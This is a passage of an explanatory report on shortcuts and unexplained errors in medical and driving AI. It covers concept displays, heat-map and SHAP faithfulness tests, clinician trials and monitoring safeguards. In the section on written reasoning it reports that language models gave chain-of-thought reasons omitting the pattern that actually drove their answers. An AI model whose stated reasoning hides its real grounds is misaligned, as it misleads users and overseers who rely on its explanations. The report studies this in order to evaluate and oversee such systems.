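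They also tried a repair, setting three patterns in GTRS to zero without retraining the planner. One pattern seemed to lower several scores at once, and the other two were closely linked to it.

| Score (1 is best) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions it would have caused | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
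| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the repair, because adding the small network had already lowered the overall score from 0.524. The repaired planner still outperformed the original, but it made about 16% less progress, so some of the gain in safety came from driving more cautiously. Nobody has tried the repair on a road. The traffic light score barely changed, so the repair provides no evidence about the correlation with the car ahead.

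### Signals that experts had not noticed

Ophthalmologists had looked at photographs of the retina for more than a century without knowing that the images could reveal a person's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients, and it distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The prediction has no medical use in itself, since clinics already know their patients' sex, but it demonstrates that a network can be accurate at a task that specialists could not do, and its answers are easy to check.

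Edward Korot and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found the same signal, although it was weaker. Their network identified sex correctly in about 87% of other UK Biobank photographs and 79% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Among the Moorfields patients with disease at the centre of the retina, its accuracy was only 69%. The retina therefore seems to carry information about sex, but part of the network's accuracy depended on who took the photographs and whose eyes they showed.

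The same Google network also estimated age, smoking and blood pressure, and those predictions are closer to what a doctor would want. A rule against any output that specialists cannot explain would have excluded them all.

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists can't do this. The team tested simple explanations, such as body size, breast density and differences in disease rates between groups, but none came close to accounting for the result. The networks still succeeded when the team filtered the X-rays until a person could see little more than a grey rectangle.

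Race is a social category, so it is not obvious what the networks were detecting. They may partly have been picking up differences in how the images were made, since William Lotter reported in 2024 that the way a hospital takes and processes a chest X-ray influences a network's predictions of race. A network's ability to recognise race can matter even if it detects nothing biological. Suppose doctors have missed more disease in Black patients than in white ones. Their records will then contain more sick Black patients labelled as healthy, and a network that can recognise race may learn to judge Black patients healthy too readily. A radiologist checking the image could not see the cue, and so could not object to its use.

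There is evidence that something like this happens. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that the medical imaging models that encoded demographic information most strongly tended to have the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Corrections narrowed the gaps at the hospital where the team had trained the models, but often not at new hospitals. In 2025 Yang and colleagues compared radiologists with models trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. The models missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than the radiologists did, and the problem was worse for people in more than one of these groups, such as Black women.

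Testing a model at a new hospital exposes reliance on a metal marker but not on recorded race, which remains detectable there. Even a real signal that is new to experts can be a shortcut when the task is to find disease. Similarly, the asthma rule accurately described the pneumonia records but was dangerous to follow.

### The car that stopped for the cyclist

The clearest example of a rescue comes from a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi developer Motional. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the method, and Nature published the finished study on 2 September 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether a person in a self-driving car could predict its behaviour better after seeing what the planner was responding to.

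The planner was an experimental one. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls it an earlier version of Motional's trained planner, competitive in performance but with "notable gaps". Kenny and colleagues added a module to the middle of it, which they call the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The combined system works as follows:

1. The planner's network turns data from the cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the scene.
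2. The added module reads this summary and estimates how strongly each of a set of named concepts applies, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. The final stage of the planner uses those estimates to score the paths that the car could take.
4. The planner puts forward the path with the best score, and a display shows the driver the estimates.

The module learned the concepts from 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Its developers also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding it would not change how the car drove. Tomov reports that driving performance on a benchmark differed by less than 1%.

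The third step distinguishes CW-Net from a program that describes a decision afterwards, because the concepts help to produce the decision. When the display gives a low value for "close to cyclist", the final stage is using that low value. The explanation is therefore faithful for this stage, but the first two steps are as opaque as before. The display can show that the planner is acting as if there were a stopped vehicle ahead, but not why. The explanation also applies to the planner with the module inside it, which may choose differently from the original in a particular case even if their average scores are nearly the same. What a reviewer learns from the modified planner may therefore not always be true of the original.

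Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver reasonably assumed the cone was the cause. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle, and the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. This result proved the driver wrong and was consistent with the display's explanation, but did not prove that explanation by itself. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's past training data.

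Anyone in the car could see that it should not have stopped near the cone. The test with a cyclist was more troubling, because the car behaved well. It stopped each time it approached the cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner had noticed the cyclist and decided to stop. But the display gave a low value for "close to cyclist", so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car when it got too close.

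The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. MIT News describes the fault less precisely, saying the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. An engineer could have found the fault by reading the planner's specification. The test shows that the display can warn someone who does not know about a fault, but it is weaker evidence that the display would reveal a fault that nobody knows about.

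The planner had a fault even though emergency braking worked, because it could not take any cyclist into account and each encounter depended entirely on this last layer of protection. If the planner had made only a rare slip, it would be fair to say there was no fault, since emergency braking is there to catch mistakes. Emergency braking also happens late, which gives the car behind less time to react, and a wet road might leave too little distance to stop. A passenger who had watched ten perfect stops would not know how small the margin was.

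The researchers then tested more people online. According to The Rundown, one experiment involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks. The second experiment compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. People who saw the concepts were better at predicting what the car would do, including during surprising events. The researchers recorded the scenes on public roads in Las Vegas with a person driving, so the experimental planner was not controlling a car in traffic.

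Nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. Predicting a car's behaviour from a recording is easier than taking over from the car in time, and The Rundown notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. It also notes that the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios.

The study's supplementary results show that the module also made mistakes in recognising its concepts. These mistakes weaken the display more as a guide to the road than as a guide to the planner. If the module wrongly reports a stopped vehicle, the final stage acts on the same wrong value, so the display still shows the driver what the car is responding to. But an unreliable display can also raise so many doubts that a driver stops paying attention to it. It can also show only the concepts that someone thought to include. If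 a planner relied on the colour of the road surface, and there was no concept for that, the driver would see nothing unusual on the display.

### Checks that a reviewer can order

A hospital or licensing authority can look for these faults without a concept layer, by asking for tests in which a shortcut or a rescue would give a different result from a sound decision.

The most direct is to change one suspected cue and leave everything else alone. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after drawing on the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. They then showed both sets to a commercial network for detecting skin cancer. Without ink, the network correctly cleared 84% of the 107 harmless moles. With ink, it cleared 46%. The moles had not changed, so the extra false alarms, about 41 of them, must have come from the ink.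 For any suspected cue, the effect is the average of

(output with the cue) − (output for the same case without it)

and for a cue that should be irrelevant, the result should be close to zero. Taking away the traffic cone and taking away the pictures in the medical questions were tests of the same kind.

This check takes little effort and its results are easy to understand, but someone first has to suspect the right cue. A test showing that ink had no effect on the network would not have ruled out an effect from the ruler that often appears beside a mole. Digital editing can also leave traces that affect the network, so it is better to change the real object where possible, as Winkler's team did.

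Testing at new sites can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, as long as the new sites differ from the old ones. Hospitals that use the same scanners and send their sickest patients to the same kind of ward may share the same shortcut. The reviewer should ask for a separate score for each hospital, because Zech's network gained much of its combined score by telling the hospitals apart. She can also ask how well the hospital's name alone predicts the disease, since a network's score of 0.93 is much less impressive if the name alone scores 0.86.

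A comparison of subgroups should include groups defined by medical differences as well as by age, sex and race. In 2020, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis, but the overall score of 0.87 did not show how much worse the network did for them. To find this, an expert had to spend time going through the images and recording who had a drain. If a group is small, the reviewer may also have to ask for extra cases from it.

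None of these comparisons would have exposed the planner that ignored cyclists if the emergency brakes had worked every time. For that, the developer has to switch the safeguards off, which is safe only in simulation, and count what the planner would have done by itself. The chance of a collision in one encounter is

P(planner chooses a dangerous path) × P(safeguard fails when it does)

Suppose one planner chooses a dangerous path in 1 of every 100 encounters with cyclists, and another does so in 1 of every 10,000. Suppose also that the brakes fail in 1 of every 100 emergencies. In 1,000 simulated encounters with the brakes enabled, each planner would probably have no collisions. With the brakes disabled, the first would have about ten collisions, while the second would still probably have none.

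The second factor in the formula needs a separate test, because a safeguard may fail in the same situations as the planner. If both rely on the same perception system and it misses a cyclist in the dark, the planner will not avoid her and the brakes will not react. The developer should therefore also simulate failures of the parts that the planner and safeguard share. A simulation includes only what somebody built into it, but recordings from test drives can fill part of that gap if they include the path the planner chose each time the safeguard overruled it.

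## Whether an added explanation can be believed and used

Many products attach an explanation to each output, such as a coloured patch on a scan or a list of the facts that counted most. If these explanations exposed shortcuts, they would save a hospital a lot of testing. Whether they do depends partly on whether they are faithful, meaning that they identify the actual cause of the output, and partly on whether they help people make better decisions. An explanation can meet one condition without the other, since a doctor may ignore a faithful explanation or accept a correct diagnosis because of an invented one.

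### Heat maps and feature scores

A heat map colours the parts of a scan that influenced the network's output most. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, makes one as follows:

1. The network processes the scan as usual. One of its last layers holds a stack of coarse grids, and each grid has high values where the network has found a particular pattern.
2. For every cell of every grid, software calculates a gradient, which is how fast the score for pneumonia, say, would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
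3. The software averages the gradients in each grid to get one weight for the whole grid.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the result to the size of the scan and lays it over the picture as colour.

A related method, LayerCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. Suppose a network has only two grids. One has a value of 4 over the left lung, the other has 3 over the metal marker in the corner, and all other cells are zero. The gradients average 0.5 in the lung grid and 0.2 in the marker grid, but the gradient is 0.1 at the active lung cell and 0.5 at the active marker cell.

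| | Heat over the lung | Heat over the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| LayerCAM | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

A radiologist would find the Grad-CAM result reassuring and the LayerCAM result alarming, although both describe the same network and scan. The results differ because the two methods measure different things, not because either was miscalculated.

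For patient records, developers often use feature scores. The best-known method, SHAP, adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a model gives the average patient on a ward a 10% risk of deteriorating, but gives one patient 40% because she is breathing fast and has low blood pressure. To calculate the risk without one of these facts, the software replaces it with values from other patients and averages the model's outputs. Say this gives 20% using only her breathing rate and 16% using only her blood pressure.

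Her breathing rate raises her risk by 10 points if the software includes it first (from 10% to 20%) and by 24 points if the software includes it after her blood pressure (from 16% to 40%). SHAP gives it the average, 17 points. Her blood pressure adds 6 points if included first and 20 if included second, so its score is 13. The two scores add up to 30 points, the gap between her 40% risk and the 10% average.

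The list of scores does not show that 14 of the 30 points arise only because both signs are abnormal at once, though it looks complete because the scores always add up. If her blood pressure returned to typical values, the model's estimate would fall by 20 points, not by 13. That change would describe the model's arithmetic, not what would happen to the patient.

### Tests of faithfulness and stability

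Researchers have no list of a network's true reasons to check an explanation against, so they look for signs that the explanation is wrong. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and compared the heat maps from before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be describing what the network learned. Some methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Grad-CAM passed, but the test rules out only the crudest kind of failure.

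A more demanding test removes the parts of each image that an explanation method ranks as most important, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. If the ranking is right, the network should lose more accuracy than it does after random removal. In 2019, many popular methods did no better than random removal, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026).

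In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists at marking the location of disease on chest X-rays. All seven did worse. This is a good reason not to use a heat map to find a tumour's edges, but it is weaker evidence about whether the maps show what the network relied on. If a network relies on a metal marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker and would therefore score badly.

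Elangovan and Ting tested stability, meaning whether an explanation stays the same when it apparently should. They trained three well-known network designs to sort chest X-rays into five groups, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. Training had two stages, and they compared the heat maps from each stage on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. Their main measure was

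overlap = (area highlighted in both maps) / (area highlighted in either map)

so that 1 means identical areas and 0 means no area in common.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears to have the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 appears to with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 X-rays, the overlap fell from 0.720 to 0.404 when the method changed. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99 by the end of training, so their accuracy did not reflect these differences.

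The experiment doesn't show which maps were right. The second stage of training altered the networks, so a map that moved may have reflected a real change. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, which suggests that the network matters too. But a company could choose whichever method made its product look more stable, and a regulator who saw only that result would not know it had done so. Elangovan and Ting therefore want companies to name the method in their applications. They also cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction, with no agreed way to decide between them.

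### Written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought") before they answer. The model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones, so this text can affect the answer, unlike a heat map that a separate program makes afterwards. But the text can also omit factors that influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

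Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model. They think fluent reasoning steps encourage doctors and patients to treat the system as an expert with a mind, and they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their concern about faithfulness is well founded, but they did not test whether the stated reasons lead doctors to worse decisions.

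Some driving models now give reasons too. Nvidia's Alpamayo R1 plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short reason, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work for Nvidia, tested whether the reason and the path change together. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded drives, then repeated each run with eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images, including visual noise, darkness and artificial fog. They counted the reason as changed if even one word differed.

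The reason changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The measured change in the planned path averaged 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. As the paper defines it, this measure combines the gaps at 64 points along the path, so it is larger than the typical gap at a single point. Dividing by √64 gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and half a metre when it did not. An error of 2.7 metres could still put a car in the wrong lane if it were sideways.

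An alarm that went off whenever the reason changed would have caught 65% of the larger path changes and given a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. In the heaviest noise, false alarms rose to 27%. A car in real fog has no clear image for comparison, so the alarm is not yet a usable monitor. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds to process each moment of driving, which is far too long for anyone to act on its reasons.

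The words and the path may change together only because both depend on the same damaged images. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped the model from writing a reason, the average distance between its planned path and the recorded car's path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Writing a reason therefore seems to help the model plan, but perhaps only because it gives the model more computation. To test whether the meaning of the words matters, someone would have to change "keep distance" to "the road is clear", leave the images alone and see whether the planned path changed to match. Motional's experimental planner, by contrast, uses the displayed concepts directly in choosing a path.

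The written reasons also did not show that the camera images were poor. The model generated equally confident statements that the lane was clear when the images were badly corrupted. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, used the same drives with a wider range of disturbances. In the quarter of cases where the path moved most, the stated action, object or reason changed in only 48%.

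In one of those cases, a change in brightness shifted the car's planned path as it approached a stop signal, but the written reason did not change. SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible causes, partly because the team had applied it to a second model, which predicted the size of the path change and accounted for only about 12% of the variation. A faithful explanation of a poor model can still be of little use to an investigator.

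### Experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect patients from a faulty system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

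Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of accuracy, with an interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. The maps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not make up for the lost accuracy.

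The heat maps failed even though they displayed the model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A more faithful map would not have helped these clinicians, because they did not act on what the existing map showed.

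Studies of prescribing have had similar results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors were no more likely to follow a recommendation when an explanation came with it. Some objected that the facts it listed made no physiological sense. A doctor has no easy way to tell whether an odd fact is a shortcut the model has learned or a real signal that her profession has missed. The paper also cites a study of psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor advice.

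Heat maps also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rates this as one of only eight low-risk studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed.

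Explanations did help in some trials. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's predictions alone. An explanation should help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and the radiologists were more likely to do both with the heat maps.

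*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct. Anything that made clinicians trust the advice more would have raised their scores, so we can't tell from the result whether the explanations were useful or only persuasive.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial of written reasoning. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's answer alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points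 higher than those who saw only an answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Some of that advantage may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the answer alone, but the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison drops the cases where AI support made the most difference.

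The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 80% of cases when it gave the list, 31% when it gave only an answer and 30% when it gave its reasoning. The reasoning therefore protected them no better than an answer alone. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists accepted it 94% of the time, which suggests that few rejected an answer because its reasoning was wrong.

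There is less evidence about people who supervise vehicles. The online tests of Motional's concept display did not involve anyone taking over from a car. A fuller experiment would measure how quickly and how often people intervene, including when the car is driving correctly.

### The dispute over approximate explanations

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned of the "false hope" of explainable AI in healthcare, and Boris Babic and colleagues called post hoc explanations "fool's gold". Both groups objected that such explanations only approximate what a black box does. Babic and colleagues argued that the explanations give doctors a rationalisation that feels like understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues added that explaining an answer does not justify it.

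Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models that they know to be false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match their actual reasoning. Hatherley and Bjerring had each criticised black boxes in earlier work, and they don't claim that explanations solve the problem. They want hospitals to combine explanations with information about a system's training data, reliability and known weaknesses.

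The two sides partly defend different claims, and different experiments test each. The tests with random weights and conflicting heat maps support the critics' claim that explanations are often unfaithful. The trials by Senoner and Spitzer support the claim that doctors can make better decisions with an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Neither trial used an AI with a deliberately planted systematic fault. Jabbour and colleagues did, and their results favour the critics on whether doctors will notice that an AI is making a consistent error, which is the most important question for safety.

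Another claim in the defence is that post hoc explanations help people predict what a system will do. It relies on a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people anticipate how a model's output would change with its inputs. The tasks were not medical, so this is only indirect evidence about doctors. The ability to predict a system's answers is still the right thing to measure, because it shows that someone has learned something about the system, which reporting more trust may not. In another study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

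Rudin's broader objection is that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be identical to it, so nobody would need the original model. This is true of an explanation of everything the model does, but an explanation of one output can be much smaller and still be correct. For example, it was correct to say that the ink raised the mole's score in the skin cancer network, although this described almost none of the network's calculations.

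An unfaithful explanation can mislead people even when it gives good reasons for a decision. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when she really fears for her own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but her colleagues would be wrong to expect a different answer once they found the money. Similarly, a doctor may be able to defend an AI system's diagnosis with reasons that did not produce it. She cannot use those reasons to predict what the system will do with the next patient, and an engineer who acts on them may repair the wrong part.

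The critics also worry that explanations encourage doctors to trust machines too much. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations carry the same risk. However, a hospital can switch off a heat map that does more harm than good. More usefully, they suggest software that makes doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or wait 30 seconds for it. Either measure might reduce over-reliance even if the system gave no explanation.

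### What to demand before approval

A company should say who will use its explanation and which decision it should improve. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research on explanations by whether it leads people to useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. By that standard, helping radiologists reject false alarms is an acceptable purpose, because someone can count the false alarms, but building trust is not.

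The kind of explanation has to suit the decision. Priyadershi and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800, a road vehicle safety standard, requires analysis of how a triggering condition leads through an error to a hazard. SHAP produces a ranked list, which does not show this chain even when the ranking is accurate. A causal model is the right kind of method, but it can still give poor results. The one the researchers built found a path to the car's behaviour for only three of the seven disturbances they tried, although all seven had an effect. A ranking may still help an investigator decide where to look first.

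A reviewer should then ask for these tests:

1. The company names the exact method and settings behind the explanation, and reports what at least one other method shows for the same cases.
2. Engineers replace the network's weights with random numbers and confirm that the explanation changes.
3. They train a copy of the system to rely on a known shortcut, such as a marker on the scan, and check that the explanation reveals it.
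4. They alter whatever the explanation names as the cause and check that the output changes as expected. For written reasoning, they also edit the reasoning itself.
5. Typical users make decisions in a randomised trial, some with the output alone and some with the explanation added. The cases include ordinary mistakes and a consistent fault, and the company reports the results for correct and incorrect outputs separately.

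The trial could include a group that receives false explanations. In 2026, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* described a small version of this, in which researchers shuffled the reasons attached to recommended insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. If doctors do just as well with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanations is not helping them.

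Small trials will rarely show whether an explanation helps the people using it. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians and still could not tell whether heat maps reduced the harm from a biased model, so a company's test on 20 doctors would reveal very little.

The tests needed depend on what the company claims. An explanation that only engineers will use to find faults may not need a trial with doctors, but it has to pass tests of faithfulness. An explanation that improves doctors' decisions without being faithful can count as part of a product that works, provided nobody presents it to patients or investigators as an account of what caused an output. If the company has no evidence that the explanation is faithful or that it improves decisions, the reviewer should judge the system as if it gave no explanation, and should ask whether users would be safer if the explanation were not shown.

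## How to limit, monitor and investigate unexplained errors

Tests and explanations will not reveal every fault in a black-box system, so the people responsible for it have to plan for errors they cannot predict. Whether they should accept the system depends partly on how well they can do this.

### Limits to set beforehand

A developer can restrict a system to the conditions in which it has performed well. A restriction to adult patients is easy to enforce using medical records, but restrictions based on road conditions are harder to enforce. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be too deep to cross and drove on at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo barred its cars from more places at times when flooding was likely. Forecasts can warn of rain but not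 of a burst water main, so a car may still meet deep water inside its permitted area and have to recognise the danger itself.

A system can also refer uncertain cases to a person. Suppose it estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease. Let M be the harm of missing the disease, F the harm of a needless treatment and c the cost of asking a specialist. The system should decide alone only in these cases:

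clear the patient if p × M < c

send the patient for treatment if (1 − p) × F < c

If M is 200 times c and F is 4 times c, the system clears patients whose estimated risk is below 0.5%, sends those above 75% for treatment and refers everyone in between. Christian Leibig and colleagues tested this kind of division on stored German mammograms in 2022. The software classified the 63% of scans it was most confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. Together they found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone.

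Referral fails when the system is confident and wrong, because no specialist sees the case. It can also make the outcome worse if the person gives the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

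Human review is also less reliable when people defer to the machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. People who supervise a car have a different problem, because they rarely have anything to correct. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles, someone who drives 40 miles a day will encounter the first one after about eight months and have a few seconds to react.

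Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, argue that an AI component in a highly automated car must either never make an error or have a monitor that detects its errors and intervenes. Since nobody can promise the former, developers often add a separate safety layer with fixed rules that people wrote and can check. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, the rule might be to brake as soon as

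v² / (2a) ≥ d

where v is the car's speed and a is how hard it can brake. At 45 mph and 7 metres per second squared, the car has to brake when the obstacle is about 29 metres away. The rule works without any knowledge of why the planner was heading for the obstacle. It fails if the layer doesn't detect the obstacle either, and it causes trouble if it detects obstacles that are not there. Sudden braking for a plastic bag can cause a crash from behind, so engineers are tempted to weaken the layer or switch it off. A fixed ceiling on the insulin doses that a program may recommend has a similar weakness, since a dose below the ceiling can still be far too high for a particular patient.

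Gradual release limits how many people encounter a new fault. The developer gives an update to a few cars or one hospital ward, compares its results with the old version's, and then releases it more widely. But a small release may not reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 2,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and the first cars to get the update meet 200 such buses, there is about a 90% chance that the fault will not appear.

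Finally, someone must be able to switch the system off safely. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. A hospital that switches off its AI needs staff who can still do the work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall, but a hospital should not assume that its staff will keep skills they have not used for years.

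### Noticing that accuracy has slipped

A hospital should count the errors that harm patients, but it may learn of a missed eye disease only when the patient loses vision two years later. It also needs earlier signs, such as how many patients the system flags, how many of those flags a specialist confirms and how many images the system cannot read. A sudden change in any of these numbers is a reason to investigate, but accuracy can fall even when they barely change.

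Suppose a chain of clinics screens 2,000 people a month for an eye disease that 100 of them have. Its autonomous system normally catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 95 healthy people. It clears the other 1,815, 10 of whom are ill. Then the clinics buy new cameras, and the system catches only 80. Nobody would notice the number flagged fall from 185 to 175, because chance alone typically moves it by about 13 in either direction.

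To find the missed cases, specialists have to re-read photographs that the system cleared. The table compares three ways of choosing which photographs to re-read. In each, the clinics act when the number of missed cases found reaches a trigger that a normally working system would reach in about one month in twenty. The last row is calculated on the assumption that 70% of missed cases are among the fifth of cleared photographs that the system scored as most suspicious.

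| Photographs re-read each month | Missed cases expected, before and after the cameras | Trigger | Chance of detecting the problem in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the system cleared | 10 and 20 | 16 | 84% |
| A random fifth | 2 and 4 | 5 | 37% |
| The most suspicious fifth | 7 and 14 | 12 | 74% |

Re-reading everything would take away most of the system's benefit. Adding up the results of the random fifth over five months would also give the clinics an 84% chance of detecting the problem, but by then the system would have missed 50 more people than usual. Re-reading the most suspicious fifth is much more efficient, but it cannot reveal a fault that makes the system confident that sick people are healthy, so the clinics should use some of their re-reads on a random sample.

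When the count reaches the trigger, the system should stop clearing people by itself until someone has found the cause. A false alarm takes up some specialists' time, but ten patients are missed for every month of delay. Some events should suspend a system whatever the count, including a serious injury that nobody can explain and a new camera or software version that nobody has tested at that site, even if a regulator approved the update in advance.

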